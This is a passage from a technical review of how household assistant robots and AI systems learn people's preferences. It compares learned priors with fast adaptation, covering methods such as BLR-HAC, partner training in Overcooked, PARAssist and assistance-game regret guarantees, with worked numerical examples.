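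Li and colleagues' robot uses only the general pattern for items rated 4.3 or higher and only the personalized one for items rated 3.8 or lower. It mixes the two for items in between, so an item rated 4.0 gets 60% of its prediction from the resident's personality. This method personalizes through a questionnaire and predicts where things are, which may not be where the person wants them. Still, it gives designers a practical way to find out which objects need personalization.

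### Unstated and changing preferences

Stating a preference does not always communicate it. In *ProVox* (2025), 26 people taught a robot system 39 different behaviors but used only 33 names for them, so at least one name referred to more than one behavior. To choose the right behavior for a shared name, the robot has to identify the speaker.

Some preferences don't exist at the start. *AcCoRD* (2026) tests shopping and travel assistants on simulated users who withhold some preferences, have to give up others as impossible, and form new ones during the conversation. For example, a runner who has never heard of carbon-fiber plates wants them after the assistant shows a shoe with them, so no opening question could have uncovered that preference. The strongest of the five language models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time. The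 models handled withheld preferences but did badly on impossible and newly formed ones, and prompting them to reason about their uncertainty didn't help.

The simulated users followed scripts, so this result shows that changing preferences are hard for an assistant but doesn't show that they are common. Newman and colleagues also assume that household preferences drift, without measuring how often. The claim about drift therefore has less support than the claim about variety.

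### What an early mistake costs

Some deviations from a person's usual arrangement are not mistakes. Ramachandruni and Chernova point out that someone may care about keeping all the mugs together but not about whether they go on the left or the right shelf. In other cases, small errors matter a lot. When Newman randomly displaced the objects on people's virtual tables, 71% of people accepted changes of up to 0.01 on the position scale, but only 30% accepted changes of up to 0.05.

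Corrections also take more effort for some people than for others. Most people can move a mug in a second, but someone who has a robot because they can't easily lift things would have to make the movement they needed help with. But Newman cites research in which users of assistive robots strongly preferred to stay in control even when that was less efficient, so people may not mind some corrections. The premise is strongest for users with limited mobility and for mistakes that are hard to undo.

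### What the marshmallow data show

Newman devotes a chapter of the thesis to evidence that assistants must keep personalizing. The chapter uses HARMONIC, a dataset of 24 people using a joystick to steer a robot arm fitted with a fork toward one of three marshmallows while eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked. Newman identified five patterns of eye and hand movement, such as looking around while the joystick is still or watching the arm as it moves. The usable hand-labeled recordings came from eight people.

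In the ordinary test, the best neural network identified the right pattern 70% of the time. When Newman held out one person at a time and trained the network on the others, the average fell to 60%, and individual results ranged from 46% to 70%. For basic eye movements such as fixations, accuracy barely changed (71% and 69%). Newman concludes from the drop for the larger patterns that general representations of behavior are unlikely to be enough for assistance that matches people's values.

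That conclusion goes further than the data. Everyone in the study had the same task, getting a marshmallow, and the study measured how they looked and steered, not what they wanted. It shows that one human model does not suit everyone equally well, which could slow adaptation, but it doesn't show that people's goals differ. The general network was also still useful for new people. Always guessing the most common pattern would be right 24% of the time, and the network kept about three-quarters of its advantage over that guess when tested on someone new. Newman did not test whether adapting the network to each person would recover the rest.

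*Coloring Between the Lines* (2025) comes closer to testing the central claim with real people. On a website, 60 people considered how a feeding robot should serve them five meals, including which dip to offer and how the robot should know they were ready for a bite. The system started with common sense from a language model, which was enough to predict that peanut butter would be an odd dip for fries, but not whether a given person wanted ketchup or barbecue sauce. It learned from each person's feedback, and its predictions of their answers became more accurate from meal to meal. No robot fed anyone, so people judged only imagined choices, but the system combined general knowledge with learning about each person, as Newman and colleagues propose.

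### How many corrections a good prior saves

A simple calculation can show how the starting point and the speed of learning fit together. As an illustration, suppose that each correction is three times as likely under the person's true goal as under any other. Every correction then triples the odds on the true goal. A belief of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so starting from a prior p, the assistant needs the smallest whole number n for which

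3ⁿ × p/(1 − p) ≥ 9.

Each correction here triples the odds. From a prior of 0.5, two corrections raise the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, a belief of 90%. From a prior of 0.1, the odds start at 1:9, and reaching 90% takes four corrections. From 0.01, the belief is only 88% after six corrections, so it takes a seventh. From 0, no number of corrections is enough. The table also gives the numbers for weaker and stronger corrections.

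| Prior on the true goal | Each correction favors it 1.5 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 17 | 7 | 4 |
| 0 | never | never | never |

Raising the prior from 0.01 to 0.1 saves six corrections if each one is weak evidence, but only two if each is strong. A good starting point therefore helps most when the person's behavior is hard to interpret. Improving how the assistant interprets corrections helps at every prior except zero.

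A starting point that suits most people leaves others with more corrections to make. Probabilities add up to one, so a designer who raises the prior on common preferences has to lower it on rare ones. In the same calculation, someone whose preference has a prior of 0.5 makes two corrections, while someone whose preference has a prior of 0.01 makes seven. Newman raises this as an ethical question about people whom the training data do not represent, and replies that fast adaptation can bring the assistant into line with them quickly. In this calculation it does, provided their preference did not start at zero, but they still have to make more corrections than people with common preferences.

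### When one of the two is enough

Suppose a household has ten dishes, each with one right place. An assistant that has a good starting point but never learns might misplace three dishes every evening. An assistant that starts by guessing but learns where a dish goes from one correction might misplace eight on the first evening and none after that.

After one evening, the learner has made eight mistakes and the assistant that doesn't learn has made three. After two evenings, the totals are eight and six, and from the third evening on, the learner is ahead. An assistant with both a good starting point and fast adaptation makes three mistakes in total. But if the kitchen is in a holiday apartment where guests stay for two nights, the learner never catches up with the assistant that doesn't learn.

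A good starting point can be enough when nearly everyone agrees, as they do about toothbrushes, or when the assistant sees each person only briefly. The assistant must also rely mostly on its starting point when its next action is final. In the block-building game with its inference ceiling, a single move by the person could not overcome a low prior.

Fast adaptation can be enough when there are few possible goals, mistakes do little harm, corrections are clear and the same person will use the assistant for a long time. Most homes have some tasks like this and others that call for a good starting point, so an assistant should have both properties even though not every task needs both.

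### How BLR-HAC works

Newman and colleagues built a method called Bootstrapped Logistic Regression for Human-Agent Collaboration (BLR-HAC) to provide both. It combines a large model that is good at making first guesses with a very small one that is cheap to update. The large one is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, which is well suited to finding patterns in sequences. The small one is a logistic regression, which turns weighted scores into probabilities. The method works as follows:

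1. The researchers simulate a large population of people. Each has a table of scores for every pairing of an object and a location, and a program that knows the table demonstrates the right placements.
2. They train the transformer on those demonstrations. It receives the recent history of states, picked objects and corrected placements, along with the object the person has just picked.
3. The transformer outputs a matrix of weights, with one row per object and one column per location. Training adjusts it so that the picked object's row has its highest weight at the right location.
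4. When the assistant meets a new person, this matrix becomes its starting point.
5. Each time the person picks an object, the assistant puts it in the location with the highest weight in that object's row.
6. If the person corrects the placement, the assistant changes the matrix directly and leaves the transformer alone.

The logistic regression uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, and the weights in an object's row are the values of its possible placements. Training adjusts the transformer to maximize the probability of the correct location.

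### One correction, worked by hand

In Newman's description, the assistant responds to a correction by subtracting the learning rate α from the weight of the location it chose and adding α to the weight of the location to which the person moved the object. Newman derives this rule using a planning shortcut called QMDP. If α is 1 and the assistant puts a blue mug on the top shelf of a three-shelf cupboard, but the person moves it to the bottom, the top shelf's weight falls by 1, the bottom shelf's weight rises by 1, and the middle shelf's weight stays the same.

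| Blue mug | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights before | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Weights after | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Probability before | 48% | 24% | 29% |
| Probability after | 15% | 20% | 66% |

Next time, the assistant will put the mug on the bottom shelf. Newman's rule is simpler than a textbook logistic regression and changes only two weights. The regression would also have lowered the middle shelf's weight a little, because it adjusts every location's weight according to that location's probability.

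When the assistant is right, its choice and the person's are the same, so the two changes cancel out and BLR-HAC accumulates no evidence, unlike the Bayesian assistant that needed forty corrections after forty dishes. If the person later wants the mug back on the top shelf, one correction restores the original weights exactly, and the assistant chooses the top shelf again.

The disadvantage is that one careless correction has the same effect as a real change of mind. In the experiments, Newman used a learning rate of 10, the highest of the three tried. At that rate, a single correction would completely outweigh starting weights like the ones in this example.

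### First guesses in the simulation

Newman tested the method using simulated people and cupboards of three sizes, with 5, 10 or 25 objects and the same number of locations. Training used 1,000 preferences from four clusters of similar people, and testing used 100 others. Newman compared the transformer with three simpler models: a linear one, a deeper linear one with more parameters, and a multi-layer perceptron, a basic neural network that can learn nonlinear patterns.

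Newman trained two versions of each model. One predicts the location directly, and the other must first output an object-by-location matrix, as BLR-HAC does. Newman calls them "no prior" and "prior", but "prior" here means a constraint on the model's structure, not a belief about the person's goals. Each table cell gives the accuracy without the constraint, then with it.

| Model | 5 objects | 10 objects | 25 objects |
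|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 41.3% / 66.5% | 21.5% / 51.8% | 9.6% / 28.9% |
| Deeper linear | 42.5% / 68.0% | 19.9% / 50.4% | 10.1% / 30.3% |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 60.5% / 75.9% | 36.1% / 65.3% | 12.0% / 35.8% |
| Transformer | 72.9% / 77.1% | 60.3% / 67.3% | 16.0% / 41.2% |

The constrained transformer was the most accurate in every cupboard. With five objects, it was barely ahead of the multi-layer perceptron, and the constraint added only about four percentage points. With 25 objects, the constraint mattered more than the choice of model, and even the simplest linear model with the constraint did better than the transformer without it.

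An assistant that learned nothing and picked a vacant place at random would be right about 46% of the time with five objects, 29% with ten and 15% with 25. Random guessing does this well because fewer places remain as the cupboard fills, and the last object has only one place to go. The transformer's 41.2% in the largest cupboard is well above 15%, but the person still corrects most placements.

Newman calls these results zero-shot because the models' parameters stayed fixed for the new person. But the models could use up to 50 items of recent history, including that person's earlier corrections, and a transformer can change its predictions in response to such a history without changing its parameters. The 41.2% therefore reflects some adaptation as well as a good starting point. The thesis does not report how accurate the first placement was.

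### Learning over twenty episodes

Newman then let the assistants adapt over 20 episodes, each a single filling of the cupboard. Newman compared BLR-HAC with a linear model that started from scratch and a transformer that took five training steps between episodes. BLR-HAC and the transformer started well ahead of the linear model, by a margin that grew with the number of objects, and later reached similar accuracy. In the largest cupboard, the linear model had not caught up after 20 episodes.

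The size of the matrix helps explain this. With five objects, 20 episodes contain 100 placements, and the matrix has only 25 weights. With 25 objects, the same 20 episodes contain 500 placements, but the matrix has 625 weights, so an assistant that starts from scratch cannot try every pairing even once.

Updating BLR-HAC's matrix takes 2·O·L operations, where O is the number of objects and L is the number of locations. That comes to 50 operations in the smallest cupboard and 1,250 in the largest, compared with about 400 million for the transformer.

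However, the experiment does not show that the transformer would have kept anyone waiting. A laptop running at a modest ten billion operations per second would do 400 million in 0.04 seconds. The transformer also learned between episodes, not between dishes. Newman counted operations but did not measure idle time. The premise about idle robots is more convincing for models thousands of times larger, such as the language models that Newman hopes to combine with BLR-HAC on a real robot.

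In another test, every simulated person switched to a different random preference after ten episodes. All three assistants became less accurate, but BLR-HAC's accuracy fell the least in every cupboard. It then did about as well as the transformer in the small and medium cupboards. In the largest one it recovered more slowly, at about the same rate as the linear model, and the transformer overtook it. Newman describes the support for BLR-HAC's ability to recover as mixed, and suggests that the transformer made better use of the larger amount of data. The transformer also shares parameters between objects, whereas BLR-HAC has to correct each object's row separately.

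The switching test shows a limit of a good starting point. BLR-HAC uses the transformer to produce its first matrix, and after that only corrections change it. A natural next experiment would be to call the transformer again after a run of unexpected mistakes, which might provide a better matrix for the new preference.

### An easy population to learn from

These tests used only simulated people, who suited the method unusually well. They chose locations by multiplying an object's code, a matrix of scores and a location's code, the same formula that BLR-HAC uses, so the assistant could always represent the true goal. The constraint on the transformer's output may have helped so much partly because it gave the model the correct form of the answer.

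The population was also easy to cover with training examples. Newman describes the test data as far from the training distribution, but by Newman's account of the sampling, both sets of preferences came from the same simulated population. An assistant that has seen 1,000 examples from four clusters should have a good idea of what the next person might be like. The experiment doesn't include the people for whom adaptation matters most, such as someone whose preference lies far from all four clusters.

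The simulated people also corrected every mistake immediately and never made one themselves, so a high learning rate did no harm. If people sometimes ignored a misplaced mug or accidentally moved it to the wrong shelf, the best rate would probably be lower, and BLR-HAC would adapt more slowly. Newman recommends tests with real people to find out whether the advantages hold outside the simulation and whether people prefer the result.

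### What one correction teaches about similar objects

As tested, BLR-HAC can't learn from a correction that a person keeps blue things on the bottom shelf, although Newman and colleagues introduce the method with that example. Each object has its own code, with no information about color or type, so correcting the blue mug changes the blue mug's row but not the blue plate's.

The transformer can partly make up for this when it produces the starting matrix. If people in the training data who put object 3 in location 2 usually put object 7 in location 4, the transformer can use one placement to predict the other. But this prediction depends on patterns in the population, and the transformer stops helping once the assistant relies on corrections alone.

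Newman studied the alternative in an earlier chapter. An assistant can describe each object by its qualities, such as material and shape, and add up the weights for those qualities. Suppose an assistant that knows only color and type starts with all weights at zero and puts a blue mug on the top shelf. The person moves it to the bottom. With α at 1, the scores change as follows:

| Object | One code per object | Codes for color and type |
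|---|---|---|
| The same blue mug | bottom +1, top −1 | bottom +2, top −2 |
| A blue plate | no change | bottom +1, top −1 |
| A white mug | no change | bottom +1, top −1 |
| A white plate | no change | no change |

If the person sorts by color, the assistant now has the right place for the blue plate but the wrong one for the white mug. When it puts the white mug on the bottom, the person moves it to the top. That correction cancels the weights for "mug" and leaves weights that put blue things on the bottom and white things on top. After two corrections, the assistant can place all four objects. If each object had its own code instead, those corrections would have taught the assistant nothing about the plates.

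Newman compared the two kinds of code on eight simulated preferences in which similar objects belonged in similar places, then made the preferences increasingly random. For the original preferences, quality codes learned slightly faster and also reduced regret on objects the assistant had not seen in training, while identity codes did not improve on those objects at all. As the preferences became more random, identity codes came to do better than quality codes on familiar objects, because they can store any arrangement.

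Identity codes require people who follow a rule to make more corrections than necessary, and quality codes don't work for people whose rule depends on a quality missing from the list, like the person who kept fragile dishes out of the children's reach. A designer could give the assistant both kinds of weight, so that it generalizes from qualities at first and uses each object's own weight to store exceptions, such as a favorite mug that belongs by the coffee machine.

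Some preferences need a different kind of description. Ramachandruni and Chernova give the example of a person who puts the peanut butter on different shelves but wants it next to the bread. A matrix of objects and locations cannot express this preference because the score for a shelf does not depend on what is already there. If an assistant relied on such a matrix, the person would seem to have changed their mind about the peanut butter every time the bread moved.

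The robot in *Pack It My Way* (2026) instead stores a correction as a relation between objects. It first places an object without knowing the resident's preference. The resident then corrects the placement through a human expert or a voice agent, and the robot records the object's new position relative to two other objects. The researchers then move those two objects and have the robot place the first object again. A robot that had stored only the corrected location would put the object back there, even though the other two had moved.

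## Ways to build the starting point and to adapt

BLR-HAC takes its first guesses from a network trained on simulated people, and adapts by changing a small table of weights. A designer can choose these two parts separately. The first guesses could also come from practice with many partners, training on many different goals, or a language or vision model that already contains a lot of information about how people live. To adapt, the assistant could update its belief, a few weights or a whole large model, or it could keep the model fixed and use the history of the person's actions as input.

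### Practicing with many partners

Most research on training with partners uses Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score. The simplest method is self-play, where a program practices with a copy of itself. The program tends to develop habits that work only with that copy. For example, it may always carry onions clockwise around the counter and so block a person who goes the other way.

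In 2019, Carroll, Shah and colleagues introduced Overcooked as a test and trained assistants with a partner that imitated recorded human games. These assistants never practiced with anyone who played differently from the people in the recordings. In 2021, Strouse, McKee and colleagues trained an assistant without human data. They first trained several self-play programs from different random starting values, then used copies saved early, midway and late in training as partners, so the assistant also practiced with clumsy players.

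Later methods differ mostly in where the variety comes from. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) lists populations of separately trained programs, random mixtures of programs, and models that generate new partner strategies. Its own method penalizes partners for entering certain states, which pushes them toward different ways of working together.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varies the kitchens as well as the partners. It builds on a 2025 finding by Jha and colleagues that practice in many kitchens makes even a self-play program a better partner for people. The assistant practiced in randomly generated kitchens with six programs, each saved at three stages of training. It also learned to predict what would happen next in the kitchen, which requires some idea of what the partner will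 do.

Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play a short game with each of six assistants. Their own assistant scored highest in both kitchens used in the study, although it had never trained in either and four of its competitors had. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. Its training partners scored 0.30 on a measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, while the most varied competing population scored 0.43. More varied partners are therefore not enough to make a better assistant, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the kitchens from the effect of the prediction task.

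The main limitation for a home assistant is that the training partners differed in habits and skill but were all rewarded for the same thing, delivering soup. The training therefore represents people with other goals badly. The assistant would probably mistake someone who cooks slowly because they enjoy it for a beginner, and might then take over the work they wanted to do.

Even the variation in skill may be too narrow. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) builds partners from known limits of human perception and movement. These partners behave roughly like real players but don't reproduce all the differences between players. Assistants trained with them did as well as the best alternatives. They did no worse when tested with partners built by a different procedure, while assistants trained with Strouse and colleagues' method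 did. The paper doesn't test the assistants with people, leaving that for a later study.

### Learning a prior over rewards

Partner training comes closer to CIRL if the partners have different goals. Before each practice session, the computer draws a θ, creates a partner who acts on it, and scores the assistant by the same θ. The assistant never sees θ, so it can score well only by learning to infer what the partner wants. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a system trains on many tasks to learn new ones quickly. BLR-HAC's transformer is a small example, since it trained on 1,000 simulated preferences.

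If the designer trains a network to predict the right next placement from the history so far, the best possible predictor is

P(next placement | history) = Σ P(next placement | history, θ) · P(θ | history),

where the sum runs over all the θ in the simulation. The last term is the belief that Bayes' rule would give. A well-trained network therefore behaves approximately as if it were updating a belief, without anyone having to list the goals, and its prior is the population that the designer simulated.

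Meta-learning can also choose starting weights that are easy to change. Suppose 70% of people keep mugs on the bottom shelf and 30% on the top. The assistant uses BLR-HAC's update rule with a learning rate of 0.1, so each correction changes the difference between the two weights by 0.2. If the designer trains the weights only to predict first placements, the bottom shelf starts ahead by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and a person who prefers the top has to correct the assistant five times. If the designer trains the weights to minimize mistakes over the whole first week, a lead of 0.1 is better. The assistant still guesses the bottom shelf first, but one correction is enough to change its guess. The average number of mistakes per person falls from 1.5 to 0.3.

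One accidental correction changes the assistant's choice, as it does with BLR-HAC at a high learning rate. The simulated people should therefore make mistakes about as often as real people do, or meta-learning will produce an assistant that changes its choice too easily.

This approach represents people badly when their preferences have a structure that the simulation never produces. If every simulated person sorts by color or type, the network will make mistakes with someone who sorts by owner, much as the earlier assistant did with the fragile dishes. Its accuracy will stop improving after the first few dishes. A designer can check for this problem by withholding a whole kind of preference from training and then testing on it, which is a harder test than withholding individual people from the same population.

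### Pretrained models as a source of likely preferences

A model trained on text and images from the internet has already seen many kitchens and dinner tables. Newman, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *DegustaBot*, tried to use this knowledge for the table-setting task that also appears in Newman's thesis. In the version that worked best in simulation, the model receives:

- pictures of tables the person has set before, with a labeled grid drawn over them;
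- pictures of the available plates, cups and cutlery, with a mark on each object;
- a picture of the empty table, and a request to set it the way the person would.

The model outputs the marks of the objects and the grid cells those objects should cover. The program queries the model several times, takes the most common choice of object, and averages the positions. The model's weights never change, so all its information about the person comes from the pictures.

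Newman and colleagues first tested three models from 2024 on invented preferences, such as a standard table setting with only red objects. GPT-4o did best. The grid tended to improve the layouts, and marked pictures helped the models choose the right objects more often than written descriptions did. Results were much worse for the real people in the online study described earlier. Only 14.5% of the model's layouts were close enough to the person's own that about seven in ten people would probably accept them. About 53% met a looser standard, at which only about one in five people would probably accept the layout.

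Even these figures are too favorable to the model, because they account only for layout. They come from people's ratings of their own tables after objects had been moved. Every plate on those tables was still one the person had chosen, but the model rarely picked the right objects.

The model did well when the objects formed a regular pattern, so people with less regular tables are among those it represents badly. All the participants were in the United States, and the researchers collected no other information about them, so the study can't show whether the model works worse for some groups than for others. The available objects included no chopsticks. A model that relies on common customs will probably err consistently toward the standard setting, so the user would keep correcting the same thing on every new table.

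### Starting from what the person says

The person can also describe what they want before the assistant starts. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) compared three ways of doing this with ten adults with paralysis. Participants watched videos of a mobile robot fetching things for a meal, then gave their preferences for its speed, its distance from them and how often it should tell them what it was doing.

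| Method | Average time | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | chose levels for seven parts of the task |
| Comparing pairs | 30 min, the limit | finished about 41 of 153 comparisons |
| Own words | 6 min 16 s | gave 73 words of feedback on average |

Participants rated using their own words as less demanding than comparing pairs on every measure of workload. The advantage over the questionnaire was much smaller. Mental and physical demand were lower than with the questionnaire, but effort and frustration were slightly higher. Shankar and colleagues attribute this increase to one participant who had just done the comparisons.

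A language model then interpreted the feedback using a standard framework from occupational therapy. For example, it might infer that someone feels unsafe when the robot comes up beside them, and write a rule for the robot to stay farther away when it is beside them. It turned the rules into decision trees made of yes-or-no questions, which people can check before the robot uses them. Three occupational therapists generally rated the results as safe and true to what participants had said.

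Nobody compared the resulting robot behavior with what the other two methods would have produced, and participants saw it only on video. The system also stops learning once it has written the rules, so, as the therapists pointed out, it wouldn't reduce its notifications as the person got used to the robot. The study supports asking people for a description as a quick way to get a personal starting point, at least for people who can speak or type, but the robot would still need some way to adapt afterward.

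### Four ways to adapt

The main ways to adapt differ in what they change, and so in what they cost and what they can fix.

| What changes | Data needed from the person | Delay | What it forgets | Recovery from a wrong start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A belief over possible goals | a few clear corrections | short if there are few goals | nothing, unless the designer allows for change | good, unless the true goal is missing or started at zero |
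| A few weights | about one correction per object or quality | almost none | whatever the latest correction contradicts | good for anything the weights can express |
| A large model | many examples or long practice | minutes to hours | possibly unrelated skills | can learn new behavior, given enough feedback |
| Only the history that the model reads | a few examples | one run of the model | whatever no longer fits in the history | limited by what the model learned in training |

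A belief also represents how uncertain the assistant is, an advantage not listed in the table. This uncertainty matters when the assistant decides whether to ask a question.

Reading the history works well when training has prepared the model to detect the relevant difference. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a simple classifier could tell from the assistant's internal state whether its partner was an early, middle or late copy, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The assistant also adjusted its behavior. In one situation, it usually put an onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, because a skilled partner could be expected to fill that pot as well. With a beginner, it tended to use another pot, so that at least one soup would get cooked. None of this required changing the assistant's weights. But its internal state mostly captured general skill rather than what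 a particular partner was about to do.

More history doesn't always help. GPT-4o's choice of objects didn't improve when it saw four tables instead of two. If the model can't pick up a person's taste from pictures, showing it more of them would help little, whereas a table of weights could at least store each correction.

### Learning from the last seven days

Aliasghari and Nejat (2026), in *PARAssist*, use a large model to describe what happens and a very small one to learn the preference. Their robot handles vague requests such as "help me with the laundry" by working out which part of the job the person would want help with. It works as follows:

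1. The robot watches what the person does alone and keeps a record of what they ask it to do.
2. A vision-language model rates each of these tasks on 15 physical and mental demands, such as reaching up, bending down or lifting.
3. Before each new request, the robot trains a logistic regression on the past seven days to predict which demands the person would rather leave to it.
4. The vision-language model proposes up to ten tasks that could fit the request and rates how relevant each one is.
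5. The robot multiplies each relevance rating by the logistic regression's score and suggests the tasks with the highest results.

Aliasghari and Nejat tested three scenarios ten times each, with a user who had previously asked for help with reaching up in the first, bending in the second and heavy lifting in the third. At least one of the robot's top two suggestions both matched that pattern and helped start the washer in 9, 10 and 10 trials, respectively. When they removed the small preference model, leaving the robot to rely on general knowledge about laundry, neither suggestion matched the pattern in 7 trials of the first scenario and 6 of the third.

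The large model caused most of the delay. It took about a minute to propose tasks at the higher reasoning setting and just over 20 seconds at the lower one, where the number of trials with suitable suggestions fell to 8, 10 and 7. Someone waiting at the washer might give up and do the job alone. The robot could then infer that they prefer to do it themselves, because it assumes people do a task alone when they don't want help.

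Because the preference model uses a chore's demands instead of the particular chore, it can apply what it learned from plates on a high shelf to detergent on a high shelf. Its seven-day window also discards old evidence. If someone hurts their shoulder and does about the same number of tasks each day, half of the robot's evidence will still come from before the injury after three and a half days, and none of it will after a week. A longer window would give steadier predictions but take longer to drop the old evidence. Aliasghari and Nejat didn't test a change like the injury. They scripted the clear patterns in their scenarios and did not run a user study, so it is unknown how well the method would work with people whose requests are less consistent.

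### Learning a new task and learning a preference

In papers on robot adaptation, "adaptation" often means learning a new physical task. For example, *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2026) starts with a large model that controls a robot from camera images and instructions. The model had learned from many kinds of robot data but failed completely at the ten simulated household tasks chosen from one benchmark.

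The MIDAS method first trains the model to imitate a single successful demonstration. It then freezes the model and uses trial and error to train a small network that edits the model's actions. Early attempts mostly fail, so MIDAS stores the successful ones separately and uses them more often in training.

| Stage | Ten simulated tasks | Two tasks on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Before the demonstration | 0% | not reported |
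| After imitating one demonstration | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| After practice with MIDAS | 91.2% | 73.5% |

The real two-armed robot needed about six hours of practice. On the harder of its two tasks, putting a knife and a donut on a plate, its success rate rose from 27% to 80% over 15 attempts.

Both the starting point and the adaptation were necessary. When Kowshik and colleagues left out the demonstration, practice never produced a success. When the model learned only by imitating its own successful attempts, the average rose only from 33.5% to 39.0%. At one difficult moment they examined closely, the action that worked was far from anything the model would have tried after the demonstration. An adaptation method that only chooses among the model's usual actions can't find a solution like that, just as Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a goal whose prior is zero.

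We can infer little from these results about learning a person's preference. In MIDAS, the robot receives a signal whenever it succeeds, and has to learn how to move. An assistant in a CIRL game may already know how to put a mug on any shelf, but only the person knows which shelf counts as a success. If each attempt took a minute and the person had to judge every one, six hours of practice would require 360 judgments.

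A skill learned this way can also be narrow. The practiced robot coped well with new colors and rephrased instructions, but its success rate fell from 88.7% to zero on five tasks where the researchers swapped the starting positions of two objects. Designers should therefore train the robot to place objects reliably in many locations before it reaches the home. It can then learn the person's preference by choosing among skills it already has, and a correction only has to change which skill it chooses.

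### What a mathematical guarantee requires

None of these tests shows that a person and an assistant will keep improving when both are learning. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* proves a result of this kind for a simple game that the two play many times. In each round:

1. The person has a preference, which may differ from the one in the last round.
2. The person takes an action that the assistant can see.
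3. The assistant responds.
4. Both receive a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on the preference and both actions.

Unlike the robot in the original CIRL game, the assistant sees the reward, but only for the response it gave.

Because the preference can change in every round, there may be no lasting preference for the assistant to learn. The person and the assistant instead have to learn a convention, meaning which response the person can get with each action. This is the coordination problem that led to such poor results with the reversed code in the paperclip game.

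The paper measures success by approximate assistance regret:

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight) − (total reward actually earned).

With α = 1, approximate regret is ordinary regret. The guarantee uses α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. If the best pair would have earned 900 over 1,000 rounds, the target is 0.632 × 900, or about 569. A person and assistant who earned 540 would have an approximate regret of about 29. If they earned 600, it would be negative.

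The target is this low because finding the best convention is computationally hard. The assistant's policy is like a menu on which each of the person's actions orders one response, and the person picks the response that is best for their current preference. Adding a response helps less when the menu already has a similar one, and problems with such diminishing returns have efficient methods that achieve at least a 1 − 1/e fraction of the best result. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in general unless RP and NP, two classes of problems that most computer scientists consider different, are the same.

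The main theorem gives efficient algorithms for both players whose approximate regret grows no faster than T^(3/4) over T rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. With sixteen times as many rounds, the bound on total regret grows about eightfold, so the bound on average regret per round halves. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the person communicate a new policy through a series of actions, the rate improves to √T.

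The assistant's part is fairly realistic. It runs a separate learning program for each action the person can take, and needs to know only its own options and the rewards it receives. In the cupboard task, it could work out those rewards from the person's corrections, if the person always corrects mistakes.

The person's part is much less realistic. They have to remember their past preferences, use an algorithm to compute a good plan for both players, and follow their half of the plan even before the assistant has learned the other half. They also have to change plans rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. Real people might settle into stable habits for other reasons, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

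The guarantee also assumes that the preferences don't react to what the players do. The paper shows that ordinary regret can grow in proportion to T if an opponent can choose each preference after watching the earlier rounds. Even without an opponent, an assistant that changes what someone wants, as in the earlier conspiracy theory example, breaks this assumption.

The theorem shows that two separate learners can find a good convention, but its guarantee may also take a very long time to become useful. Suppose each player has ten actions. Ignoring logarithms and unknown constants, the limit on the average shortfall drops below 0.1 per round only after about a trillion rounds, or about four million with the agreed code. A household that puts away 20 dishes a day would take more than 500 years to reach four million. Actual learning could be much faster, because these are worst-case limits and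 the paper says their dependence on the number of actions may be loose.

### Matching the methods to the situation

The right combination of methods depends on whom the assistant will serve and how serious its mistakes would be. None of these studies compared all the options on the same people, so the suggestions below are based on each method's strengths and weaknesses.

| Situation | Starting point | Adaptation | Warning sign |
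|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar users | a prior learned from their data, or from simulated people with realistic goals | a few weights, so that each correction counts at once | good average results hide a few people who correct the assistant constantly |
| Unusual users | the person's own description, plus a broad prior that rules nothing out | weights for qualities, with separate weights for exceptions | accuracy stops improving after the first few corrections |
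| Drifting preferences | a general prior that is easy to change | a belief that allows for switches, or regular retraining on recent days | mistakes rise suddenly, or the assistant forgets rare chores |
| Costly errors | stated preferences in the form of rules that an expert can check | cautious changes to a belief, with no learning by trial and error in the home | the assistant acts confidently in a situation that its rules don't cover |

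## Deciding whether to act, ask or defer

An assistant that is 70% sure a mug belongs on the bottom shelf should probably put it there, but if it is 70% sure its owner wants a chipped mug thrown away, it should ask first. The owner can easily move a mug from the wrong shelf but can't get one back after the garbage is collected. So besides how confident it is, the assistant has to consider how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and how much trouble a question would be.

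The best policy in an assistance POMDP takes all of this into account. Finding that policy takes too much computation in most realistic tasks, so designers use shortcuts, which can leave out the reason for asking.

### A shortcut that never pays for information

QMDP, the shortcut from which Newman derived BLR-HAC's update rule, starts by pretending that the assistant knows θ. For each possible θ, it calculates the value Q(s, a; θ) of each of the assistant's actions. It then averages these values using the assistant's belief b:

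Q_MDP(b, a) = Σ b(θ) · Q(s, a; θ)

QMDP chooses the action with the highest average Q value under the assistant's beliefs about θ. This average accounts for the chance that the next action is wrong, but each Q value is calculated as if the assistant will know the true θ from then on, whatever it does next.

Suppose a person has one of two intents, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the assistant has only one chance to act. Success earns a reward of 1, asking a question carries a penalty of 0.1, and waiting carries no penalty. QMDP assigns a value of 0.7 to acting on the more likely intent. It assigns 0.9 to asking, because it assumes the assistant will know the intent afterward. It makes the same assumption about waiting, so it assigns waiting a value of 1. The assistant waits, gets no new information, repeats the calculation and waits again. If waiting were impossible, the assistant would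 ask a question, but QMDP would assign the same value to a question that reveals nothing about the intent.

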